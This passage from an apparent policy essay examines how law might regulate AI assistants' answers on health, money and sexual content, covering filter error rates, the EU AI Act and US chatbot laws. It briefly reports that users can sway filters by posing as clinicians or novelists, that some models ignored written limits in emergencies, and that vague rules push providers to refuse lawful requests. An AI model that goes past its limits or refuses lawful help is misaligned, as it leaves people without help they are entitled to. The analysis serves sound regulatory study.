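False credentials are easier to prove than poor advice. An investigator needs only a transcript and the state's register of licence holders, whereas a case about the quality of the advice needs expert witnesses. Companies that run companion apps can argue that the characters are fictional and that the app says so. That defence is reasonable for a doctor in a hospital drama, but much weaker when a user describes real symptoms and the character gives a licence number.

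### How far a state may license talk

Because advice consists of words, licensing it in the United States can conflict with the First Amendment. In *Lowe*, the majority avoided this problem by interpreting the Act narrowly. Justice White and two colleagues thought that the Act did cover Lowe and that banning his newsletters was unconstitutional. White proposed that someone who personally takes on a client's affairs and exercises judgment in light of that client's needs is practising a profession, which the government may license. Without that personal connection, in his view, the government is restricting speech.

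Some lower courts built on this idea to give "professional speech" less protection than other speech. The Supreme Court refused to recognise such a category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required in pregnancy centres. It still allowed states to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, for example by requiring surgeons to explain the risks of an operation.

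That left it unclear how to treat a service that consists only of speech. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for a retired Texas vet who had advised pet owners by email. The state required vets to examine an animal in person first, and the court held that this rule, as applied to the emails, restricted the vet's speech without sufficient justification. His situation is similar to that of an AI assistant, which also gives individual written advice about patients it has never examined.

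In *Chiles v. Salazar*, a licensed counsellor, Kaley Chiles, challenged a Colorado law that forbade therapists to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. An appeals court upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct, but the Supreme Court reversed in March 2026 by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that, as applied to Chiles's talk therapy, the law restricted speech according to its viewpoint, because it allowed counsellors to support a young client's identity but not to help the client change it. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply a much stricter test.

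Justice Kagan wrote in a concurring opinion that a law restricting therapists' speech without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the ruling endangered the states' long-standing power to regulate medical treatment that practitioners deliver by speaking.

The Illinois law is closer to the case that Kagan left open, since it bars unlicensed AI therapy whatever the AI recommends. Illinois can no longer assume that courts will treat therapy as conduct rather than speech. But unlike Colorado, it can argue that its law does not restrict what human counsellors say, and that a chatbot's output is not speech, which is unsettled. Users could still claim a right to receive that output, as Character.AI's lawyers did on behalf of its users.

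Rules about titles are much easier to defend, because the First Amendment does not protect false commercial claims. California could probably stop a provider from calling its assistant a financial adviser with little constitutional risk. A state that required the provider to get a licence before the assistant could discuss the woman's pension would have to justify restricting the conversation itself. The state's best argument would be White's distinction, because the assistant's answer takes account of her age, savings and plans.

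## Classifying each output by its content

A state that has trouble licensing a conversation about a pension could instead regulate the pension answer itself and leave the provider unlicensed. Under output classification, the rules that apply to each answer depend on its content. The explicit story in the running example would trigger the duties for sexual material, the reply about the pills would trigger those for medical advice, and help with a spreadsheet would trigger none. Regulators would not have to decide whether the whole assistant is a medical device or an investment adviser.

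The argument for this approach has four premises:

1. Harm follows content. A reply that wrongly tells the woman to take two blood-pressure pills is as dangerous from a general-purpose assistant as from a health app.
2. A person or a program can tell the category from the output.
3. The provider can meet the duty when it gives the answer.
4. Someone can check whether the provider met it.

If all four hold, a rule burdens only the answers that need it. If 2% of an assistant's replies were explicit, only those replies would require an age check, whereas a lowered Texas threshold would require one for the whole service. A company also couldn't change the status of an answer by rewording its marketing. The same sentence about chest pain would carry the same duty whether it came from the chatbot sold as "AI Doctor" or from ordinary ChatGPT.

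### From request to duty

The process would run as follows:

1. The user sends a request.
2. The model drafts an answer, which the user cannot see yet.
3. A content filter reads the draft and scores it for each regulated category.
4. The provider's system compares each score with a threshold. A score above the threshold puts the draft in that category.
5. The category determines the duty, which may be to refuse, add a warning, check the user's age, keep a record or refer the user to a person.

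The woman would get the explicit story if the provider already had proof that she was an adult. The reply about the pills would include advice to ring a pharmacist. The provider might log the pension answer, or the assistant might ask about her debts and other savings before giving it. Some filters already use categories like these. A list of sixteen reproduced in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) includes adult content, tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of medicine and law.

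Google researchers have built a working version for medicine. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients but leaves individualised medical advice to a doctor. One part of the system writes each reply, and another checks it for such advice and can remove any it finds. After the interview, the system writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A doctor edits and approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

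In 60 simulated consultations with actors, g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and early-career doctors who also had to interview patients without advising them. The researchers acknowledge that the setup probably underestimates the clinicians, who do not normally work this way. But the study shows that a provider can use the content of a draft to decide when to bring in a person. A consumer assistant has no doctor to review its drafts, and someone would have to pay for one.

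The third premise fails for some existing duties. A provider cannot carry out premarket review or obtain a firm's authorisation in the seconds before a reply appears. An output rule therefore works only for duties that software can perform or start in that time. A legislature that wants evidence of safety before launch needs a different kind of rule.

#### Filtering the request or the answer

Providers can filter requests, draft answers or both, and filtering answers seems to work better. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) built a filter for reviewing logged conversations and tested it on 3,195 requests and 4,338 answers. When they let it flag up to 5% of the harmless items, it caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and 93.2% of the harmful answers. This is probably because a request often leaves the user's aim unclear, whereas the answer contains the material itself.

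Blocking requests before the model sees them also makes refusals less helpful. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters that blocked high-risk medical questions this way. The user got a standard refusal, whereas the model alone could have written one that explained the danger and responded to the situation. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a milder design, in which the system attaches the filter's label and explanation to the request before the model answers. That works only if the model follows the advice, and the models that Weissman and colleagues tested did not follow their written limits in emergencies.

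### How many flags would be wrong

To illustrate the main difficulty with the second premise, suppose users send an assistant a million messages, 2% of which fall into some regulated category. A filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

- It correctly flags 95% of 20,000 messages, which is 19,000.
- It wrongly flags 2% of 980,000 messages, which is 19,600.

More than half the flags are wrong, although the filter is right about 98% of the time. Harmless messages outnumber regulated ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the others. In general,

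share of flags that are correct = *rc* / (*rc* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

where *r* is the regulated share of messages, *c* is the fraction of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the fraction of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. For nine flags in ten to be correct in this example, *f* would have to fall from 2% to about 0.2%.

The seriousness of the 19,600 errors depends on the duty. An unnecessary warning gives the reader one extra sentence to read. An unnecessary age check takes an adult a few minutes, but only once if the provider remembers the result. An unnecessary refusal denies someone lawful help, and an unnecessary report to an authority is worse. The same filter may therefore be accurate enough to trigger warnings and age checks but not refusals.

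#### Measured error rates

The assumption of 2% false flags is slightly optimistic. *PGuard* (2026) tested filters on real, harmless text traffic and found that they stopped 3.69% to 5.05% of requests and 2.32% to 2.80% of answers, depending on the version.

Filters wrongly flag harmless content at higher and more varied rates on test sets. At their default settings, the eight filters that Ovalle and colleagues compared wrongly flagged between 4.8% and 29.3% of harmless requests, and between 1.7% and 12.8% of harmless answers. Their own filter wrongly flagged 11.6% of the requests and 5.8% of the answers. The test included harmless questions that sound suspicious, so everyday traffic should produce fewer errors. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters and found that some blocked much safe content while others let unsafe content through. A rule that only required providers to "use a filter" would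 therefore leave users with very different products.

Most of these filters look for harms such as weapons, fraud and violence. Of the 14 categories that Ovalle and colleagues used, only sexual content matches a request in the running example. Their filter caught 51 of 52 such answers at the 5% limit. Filters have more trouble with advice. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), general filters often perform poorly on the technical language of finance, healthcare and law.

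The clearest measurement for advice comes from IBM's *Backprompting* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small model trained to tell health advice from other text, including general health information. On a test set of expert quality, the model caught 85% of the advice, and 90% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply that advice made up about 60% of the test set and that the model wrongly flagged about 14% of the other texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model, caught 93% of the advice but wrongly flagged about 36% of the other texts.

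The table applies these rates to a million messages.

| Error rates used | Regulated share | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative filter | 2% | 19,000 | 19,600 | 49% |
| Illustrative filter, personal finance questions only | 0.65% | 6,175 | 19,870 | 24% |
| Ovalle and colleagues' filter on answers, 5% limit | 2% | 18,640 | 49,000 | 28% |
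| Cheng and colleagues' health-advice detector | 2% | about 17,000 | about 140,000 | 11% |

The last row is too pessimistic for a real assistant. Most of what people ask has nothing to do with health, and a detector should clear a reply about spreadsheets more easily than a paragraph about cholesterol. Sorting messages by topic first would take little compute and would remove most of these false flags. The remaining errors would mainly affect people who ask general health questions, and they are also the most likely to lose something useful if the duty is to refuse.

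### The same words in different conversations

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for a scene in which a careless nurse tells a patient to take two tablets at once, and the woman in the running example asks the same assistant about her own missed pill. Both answers could contain the sentence "Take both now, you'll be fine," which would be dialogue in the novel but dangerous advice to the woman. This weakens both of the first two premises, because the same words can pose different risks and don't show which risk applies.

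A reader's circumstances matter even when the purpose is clear. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* examined 400 real health conversations from four countries and rated 128 of them high-risk. In 61 of those, the advice was wrong or harmful. Some of it was unsafe because it concerned someone vulnerable, such as an infant. A filter that checks only the answer might not flag an adult dose given for an infant.

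Each output can be classified within its conversation. Ovalle and colleagues' filter already does this by scoring the latest message with the earlier turns as context, so it could take the request for a nurse scene into account when scoring the sentence about tablets. But the user supplies that context and can invent it, for example by writing like a clinician. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, sent the same 19 mental health cases to 41 models, written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. When models mentioned antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to supposed clinicians and in 4 of 82 mentions to supposed caregivers and patients.

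An output rule need not make the provider responsible for every convincing lie, just as a shop that sells alcohol to an adult is not responsible for what the adult later does with it. The rule could depend on what a reasonable reader of the whole conversation would have understood. That would excuse the provider when a user convincingly poses as a novelist, but not when the supposed novel has no characters and the user asks which of her own tablets the nurse means.

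#### Categories that emerge slowly

Some categories cannot be identified from any single message. For example, a man might spend an hour asking an assistant how funds work, mentioning his age and savings, and then ask which of three funds would suit him. If the assistant answers "The second," it has made a personal recommendation under British law, but a filter that reads only that answer would not detect it. A filter that reads one message at a time can also miss a roleplay that gradually becomes sexual.

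Having the filter read the whole conversation solves much of this. Ovalle and colleagues trained their filter on conversations of up to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and reported no decline in its scores on conversations four times as long. Memory across conversations is harder to handle, because the filter would need the same memories as the assistant, including any that the provider has condensed into a short profile.

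Some harms may not fit any category that applies to a single answer. A teenager who comes to depend on a companion chatbot may have received thousands of replies, each of them friendly and lawful. Classifying each output does little to address such harms unless the law defines a category for the pattern of replies, which would mean classifying the pattern rather than each output.

### Two categories at once, and categories with vague edges

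One answer can fall into two categories. For example, a 15-year-old might ask how emergency contraception works and whether it is too late to take it. A filter might classify the reply as both sexual content and medical advice. If the first category requires an age check and the second requires prompt referral to a pharmacist, the provider cannot simply apply both rules, because the age check could delay the referral and emergency contraception works better the sooner she takes it.

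A classifier can easily represent the overlap by scoring each category independently, as Ovalle and colleagues do, so that one item can trigger several. In their results, the label is often less certain than the decision to flag. Their filter caught 86.5% of harmful sexual requests under at least one category but only 74.0% under the sexual category, because many of these requests overlap with sex crimes. This matters little if every category leads to the same review, but more if the category decides which regulator is responsible and what the user sees.

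Overlapping rules are common outside AI. A bank's television advertisement has to satisfy both advertising and financial rules, and nobody thinks this makes either set unworkable. An output regime would need a rule for which duty takes priority when duties conflict. A rule such as "Never delay urgent medical information for an age check" would settle the contraception example, although someone would still have to define "urgent".

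Vague definitions are a more serious problem. Cheng and colleagues count any explicit recommendation of what a person should do as health advice, which would include the sentence "People who miss a dose should not take two at once." Vedadi and colleagues count only diagnoses and recommendations tailored to the individual, which would exclude it. Both definitions are reasonable, and a statute that said only "medical advice" would leave providers to guess which one applies.

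A provider that has to guess will usually refuse too much, because it pays a fine for missing a regulated answer but seldom pays anything for withholding a lawful one. Users could lose many lawful answers as a result. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed their filter to flag 10% of harmless requests instead of 5%, it caught 88.6% of the harmful ones instead of 78.6%. If 2% of a million requests are harmful, the 10% setting catches 2,000 more of them and flags 49,000 more harmless ones. A provider that fears fines may be willing to refuse about 25 lawful requests for each extra violation it prevents.

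Legislators can change that incentive. They can protect providers that use reasonable safeguards, as the Texas law on sexual images does, and in some cases require a warning instead of a refusal. They can also publish worked examples before enforcing anything, which would help with the fair-notice objection that defeated the FCC in the *Fox* case. These measures make a provider's good-faith mistakes less costly, though the definitions remain imprecise.

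### Checking private conversations

Most conversations with an assistant are private, so the fourth premise seems to require someone to read them. A filter already processes every message it scores, which may trouble some users, but human review of flagged messages is much more intrusive. Staff also could not review every flagged message. If a service sends a billion replies a day and its filter flags 5% of the harmless ones, reviewers would receive about 50 million harmless replies daily.

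A regulator can learn a good deal without monitoring users' chats. Its staff can open test accounts, as Common Sense Media's testers did, and check whether the provider meets the duty that applies to each answer. The provider can record each output's label and the action it took, without the text, which would show how often it refused, warned or checked ages. Users can also include transcripts in their complaints.

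These methods are enough to catch a provider that has no working filter, but they are weaker at measuring a filter that mostly works. Test accounts show only how the assistant treats the prompts testers think of. A record of labels omits every answer the filter missed. A user who receives bad pension advice may not find out for years, so complaints would arrive late.

Any audit also needs correct labels to compare with the filter's, and people do not always agree on them. Flathers and colleagues had pairs of human coders decide whether a reply advised the user to consult a professional, a seemingly easy question. The pairs agreed on 77% of replies, only moderately better than chance given how common such advice is. Ovalle and colleagues used language models to label the answers in their main test, so their figures measure agreement with other models. Before enforcing an output rule, a regulator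 would have to write labelling instructions, test whether its own staff apply them consistently, and set penalties that allow for the remaining disagreement.

### How often assistants warn and refer

Warnings are the lightest of the output duties, and assistants have long given them voluntarily, though researchers disagree sharply about how often. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released from 2022 to 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the starting point is uncertain, but the decline continues through the later years, which cover several companies.

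The same study found disclaimers on only 2.5% of answers about the safety of medicines, the topic that covers the woman's question about two pills. That was the lowest rate among the study's five topics. For medical images, more accurate models tended to give fewer disclaimers. Developers may have removed the warnings as the answers improved, or trained the models to sound more confident, but the researchers could not tell which.

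*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers gave four models 227 real questions from patients in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers pointed to a medical professional. All four models referred people more firmly when the case was more urgent.

The studies counted different things. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model is not a doctor or not qualified to advise, not advice to see a doctor. Flathers and colleagues counted both in the same 35,055 mental health answers and found that 85% recommended a professional, while 11% included a statement that the model was unqualified. The software that did the counting identified recommendations more readily than people, who found one in only 74% of the replies they checked. Statements that the model was unqualified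 appeared in under 2% of answers from 21 of the 41 models, but in 91% of answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus.

A duty to refer users to a professional would therefore require modest changes from most providers, while a duty to state that the assistant is not a doctor would require large ones. Referral is more useful because it tells the woman what to do next, whereas she already knows she is not talking to a doctor.

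High averages also hide failures in high-risk conversations. In 56 of the 128 high-risk conversations in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice*, the model went beyond what it should handle without a referral or failed to point to urgent care in a probable emergency. A content filter detects what an answer contains, so catching these failures takes a second check for missing referrals or urgent-care advice.

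Providers cannot yet count on a standard warning to shift responsibility either. In May 2026, a Munich court barred Google from repeating false statements about certain publishers in its AI summaries. According to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), the court rejected the argument that telling users to verify results relieves the provider of responsibility for them. But the ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not health, and the Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* gave ChatGPT's warnings considerable weight.

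### Marks and labels under the AI Act

Two laws already apply to individual outputs, and neither relies on a filter to interpret what an answer means, which is the hardest part of the mechanism.

The first is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as AI-generated. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

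This duty applies whatever the output is about. The explicit story, the reply about the pills and the pension answer must all be marked, and the provider knows that its own model wrote them. The Commission's guidelines exclude some outputs, such as source code and very short strings of characters, and the Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. No one has to decide whether a letter contains advice, though a provider may have to argue about whether a heavy rewrite of someone's letter is still editing.

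Those who use AI in a professional capacity have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed it or an editor has taken responsibility for it. A health blogger who published the assistant's reply about missed doses without review would have to label it, but the woman who received the same reply in a private chat would not. This duty also depends on context, but it falls on the person who knows the context.

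The provider's mark does not have to be visible to people. IP Stars asks in a commentary how often anyone uses a detection tool to check for AI origin, and most readers probably never do. Marks are more useful to platforms and investigators that can scan many files at once. They also don't show whether the content is harmful. Marking a nude image of a woman who never consented does not make it harmless, and EU legislators addressed such images by banning the systems that make them.

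### Removal under the Take It Down Act

The American law on such images, the Take It Down Act of 2025, covers both real pictures and "digital forgeries" made with AI or other software. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish them without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Platforms must give people a way to request removal, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026).

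The law does not require a platform to recognise a forbidden image in advance. The person pictured can recognise it and knows whether she consented, which a filter cannot determine from the image. This also makes compliance simple to check. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC can look for the required notice on a platform's site, and a single complaint showing a valid request and an image still online is enough to establish a violation. Nobody has to monitor private messages to find violations.

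The arrangement can lead to something like over-refusal, because the penalty applies to leaving an image up, and a platform that doubts a request therefore has good reason to remove a lawful picture anyway. The arrangement also depends on publication. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a covered platform is one that provides a forum for content from users. That definition fits a social network but probably not an assistant that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. The woman depicted also cannot request the removal of an image that she doesn't know exists.

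Medical and financial answers are harder to regulate this way. With an intimate image, the obvious complainant is someone other than the user, whereas the person harmed by bad medical or financial advice is usually the user who relied on it. By the time users know enough to complain, they may already have taken the pills or moved the money, and a rule requiring removal within 48 hours would not undo that.

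## Giving the whole product one classification

Under product classification, a regulator gives the whole assistant one legal status that governs every answer, so no filter has to separate explicit stories from advice about pills. The status applies in advance, whereas a takedown duty applies only after someone has published a harmful picture and someone else has found it.

A regulator could choose that status in three ways:

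- Under a strictest-category rule, the most demanding category that the assistant touches governs all of it. If that category is medical devices, the assistant is a medical device even while it writes a poem.
- Under a main-purpose rule, the regulator asks what the product is mostly for and applies that category alone.
- Legislators could also create a new category for such products, with its own duties.

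### The shared case for one status

All three rely on one company controlling the training, settings and filters for every subject. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing legal duties among AI companies by principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. The provider of a consumer assistant ranks high on each, because it trains the model, knows from its own data what people ask and collects the subscriptions. The case is weaker when another company builds on the model, as when a hospital adds its own instructions and patient records and so controls part of what its patients read.

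Supporters can also argue that a single set of duties is easier to audit, because the provider would keep one risk assessment and one incident log and answer to one supervisor. But an auditor who checks whether the provider "tests for serious harms" has to decide which harms count. The list would probably include wrong doses, sexual material and bad investment advice, so the audit would still rely on the categories that the single classification was meant to replace.

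Finally, each user deals with one product. The woman in the running example asks about her pills and her pension in the same window, and she isn't told that her legal protection may differ between the two answers. A single classification would make it easier for her to know what protection to expect. This argument is weaker across different users, since ChatGPT already has a separate version for teenagers.

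These points support giving providers some duties that cover the whole assistant, but they don't show that those duties should be the ones that apply to pornography sites or insulin pumps.

### Classifying by main purpose

Courts already classify some mixed businesses by their main part. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice decided a case that a Barcelona taxi drivers' association had brought against Uber. Uber argued that it only ran an app connecting passengers with drivers, and EU law limits how far governments can restrict online services of that kind. The Court held that the app was an integral part of a service whose main component was transport, so governments could regulate Uber as a transport business. It found that the non-professional drivers would not have offered rides without the app, and that Uber had decisive influence over the terms because it set the maximum fare, took the payment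 and could exclude drivers.

Two years later the Court reached the opposite result for Airbnb, after a French tourism association argued that the company should follow the licensing rules for estate agents. Hosts and guests could find each other through agents, classified advertisements and other websites, and Airbnb did not set the rents. The company also offered photography, insurance and a guarantee against damage, but the Court treated these as secondary services that did not change the nature of the main one.

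An AI provider has more influence over an answer about pills than Uber had over a ride, because there is no independent driver. But the Court in the Uber case also relied on transport being the main component of the service, and a general-purpose assistant has no regulated main component. *Bowling with ChatGPT* found that health and finance each made up only about a tenth of conversations. By the reasoning in the Airbnb case, medical answers would resemble the photography service Airbnb offered hosts, and the assistant would stay outside medical law.

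A main-purpose rule would therefore classify a symptom checker with 10,000 users as medical but not ChatGPT, although ChatGPT answers far more health questions. A provider could also make its product less likely to fall into any category by adding unrelated features, much as it could lower its share of sexual material under the Texas test by adding other material.

Airbnb's victory left fewer gaps in regulation because other people still had duties, such as hosts in Paris, who had to follow the city's rules on short lets. An AI assistant has no equivalent of the host, so if its medical answers are treated as a sideline, the medical rules may apply to nobody.

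#### Primary mode of action

American law has a better rule for products that combine drugs, devices or biological products such as vaccines. The FDA assigns each one to a review centre according to its "primary mode of action", the action that provides its most important therapeutic effect. A drug-coated stent, for example, is a mesh tube that props open an artery and releases a drug to stop it from narrowing again. Propping the artery open is the more important effect, so the device centre leads the review. If the tube were only a way of delivering the drug, the drug centre would lead.

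When a product has no clear primary action, the FDA assigns it to the centre that handles combinations raising similar safety questions. If there is no such centre, the product goes to the one with the most expertise in its most significant safety questions. A contact lens that corrects short sight and releases a glaucoma drug might be such a product.

The main difference from the Uber and Airbnb cases is that this rule only decides who leads. The FDA would review the stent, including its drug, whichever centre took charge. A similar rule could name a lead regulator for assistants without treating them as if they did only one thing, and the fallback would work even for a product with no main purpose. But unlike the FDA's centres, the FDA, the SEC and a state attorney general do not all answer to one commissioner, and the FDA has no power over pension advice, so Congress would have to create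 the arrangement.

### Applying the strictest category to everything

Under some existing laws, one regulated part can determine the status of the whole product. European device law, for example, covers products with both a medical and a non-medical purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. If a provider claimed a medical purpose for its assistant, the assistant's other uses would not exempt it.

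A single classification makes sense when people cannot separate a product's parts. A biscuit with a prescription drug baked into it should count as a medicine, flour included, because nobody can eat the flour without taking the drug. But someone can get spreadsheet help from an AI assistant without receiving advice about doses.

Choosing the strictest category also assumes that a regulator can rank the categories. An age check, premarket review and a financial firm's authorisation protect against different things, and none includes the others. Premarket review is probably the most expensive for the provider, but it would not keep a 13-year-old from reading the explicit story. A regulator that wanted every protection would have to impose all three on the whole assistant.

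According to Anthropic, requests for personal guidance on health or money made up about 2.25% of Claude conversations, which suggests that a strictest-category rule would mostly affect ordinary conversations. People who wanted help with a cover letter, for example, would have to prove their age and use a model that had passed medical review.

The reviewed model would often be out of date by the time the review ended. The FDA aims to decide its most common type of device application within 90 days of review, and a new kind of device usually takes longer. If a provider updated its model every six weeks, two newer versions would be ready before the first one's review ended. The FDA lets makers of AI devices get some future changes approved in advance, which would help with small updates but probably not with a new model that behaves differently on every subject.

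A provider could avoid most of these costs by refusing the 2.25%, which might be the only option a small company could afford. Most assistants could then refuse to discuss blood pressure, and the few companies that could pay for review would face less competition.

A strict rule for the whole product is easier to defend when the provider can remove the forbidden behaviour without losing anything useful. The EU's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or economic situation and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm as a result. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this ban depends on the system's objective or its effect, so a provider cannot escape it by saying that its assistant had another purpose. The EU ban on nudification systems applies to general-purpose products in a similar way. In both cases the provider can remove the behaviour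 and keep offering everything else, whereas removing medical advice would also remove valuable correct answers.

### The AI Act's category for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has the most developed new category, the "general-purpose AI system". The Act's definitions, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describe it as a system that uses a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. A model is the trained network, and a system is the application people use, so ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

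#### Duties on the model

Articles 51 to 55 of the Act cover general-purpose models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that level, and the provider of a model above it can argue that the model does not have systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the additional duties include evaluating the model, reporting incidents and protecting the model against cyberattacks. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties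 on models since 2 August 2026.

These duties apply to the model whatever people ask it, but they contain few requirements specific to any one subject. Unlike device law, they do not require the provider to show in advance that the answer about the blood-pressure pills is correct. If the woman ended up in hospital because of that answer, the provider would probably have to report the harm, since the EU's code of practice for these models treats serious harm to a person's health as a reportable incident.

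The category can also exclude dangerous products. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that ESM3, a model that designs proteins, could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, although other researchers doubt that such tools add much to the real danger. ESM3's smallest version took about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train, ten times the level at which the Commission's guidelines suggest that a model may be general-purpose. But under the guidelines, such a model should also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 generates proteins. Only a general-purpose model can have systemic risk under the Act, so the heavier duties seem not to apply to ESM3.

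Qureshi and colleagues argue that the legislators had biological risks in mind, since an annex to the Act lists biological sequences as a type of input and output to consider. Their case shows that breadth is a poor measure of danger, because a model that does only one kind of thing can still need close supervision.

#### When an assistant becomes high-risk

An AI system, as opposed to a model, can be "high-risk" because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, grading students and assessing credit. High-risk systems need risk management, good data practices, documentation, automatic logs and human oversight, among other things.

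The running example fits this scheme badly. The list includes neither explicit fiction nor a recommendation to buy a pension fund. The advice about pills could count only through medical device law. An employer who pastes forty CVs into the same assistant and asks for a ranking comes much closer to a listed use.

Whether that possibility makes the whole assistant high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would treat high-risk uses as part of that purpose, and the system as high-risk, if the provider presents the system as useful across many contexts and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies especially when such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing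 promote them.

The draft comes close to a strictest-category rule, because one foreseeable use in a category could bring the entire system into it. European medical device law does nearly the opposite and usually leaves out general-purpose software.

A provider can avoid this result by clearly excluding the listed uses in all its materials. The trade publication CEE Legal Matters reported in *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that some providers had already begun restricting uses, because the Act could support arguments on either side. A regulator could argue that a provider that permits a high-risk use has accepted it as a function of its system, while the provider could argue that the customer who chooses that use should carry most of the responsibility.

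If a provider excludes recruitment and an employer ranks applicants with the assistant anyway, the provider's duties may move to the employer. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The original provider normally has to supply documentation, explain known failures and allow testing, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to document a model it cannot inspect, so in practice it would probably have to stop using the assistant to rank applicants.

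It is unclear whether typing a request is enough to change a system's intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that it is harder to determine the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems and of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

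None of the high-risk rules applies yet. The EU's amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management.

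#### One supervisor for the whole assistant

The AI Act also makes one body responsible for most assistants. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The exceptions include AI related to medical devices and other regulated products, which national authorities still supervise.

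The AI Office also has sole charge of any AI system that is, or is built into, a very large online search engine, and Article 75 lists no exceptions for this group. The Commission designated ChatGPT as such a search engine in August. If ChatGPT Health became a medical device in Europe, one part of Article 75 would put national authorities in charge of it, and the other might put the AI Office in charge. The outcome could depend on how much of ChatGPT the designation covers, which is still uncertain.

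Like the FDA's arrangement for combination products, Article 75 of the AI Act assigns a supervisor without replacing the underlying rules. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system and impose fines, but only under the AI Act, so it cannot decide whether giving an answer about a pension required a financial licence.

### Companion-chatbot laws

American states have created a narrower category for chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human features and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions.

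The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, internal operations, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants on stand-alone speakers. The first exclusion may not cover an assistant such as ChatGPT, because people use it for conversation as well as productivity. With its memory and friendly manner, it can probably sustain a relationship in the sense of the law.

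New York's law, in force since November 2025, focuses more on design. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Because this exclusion depends on a system's main purpose, a general-purpose assistant has a better chance of falling outside this law.

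| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| App offering a romantic partner with memory | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably covered | Uncertain, and excluded if its main design and marketing are for efficiency or research |
| Bank's customer service bot | Excluded | Excluded |
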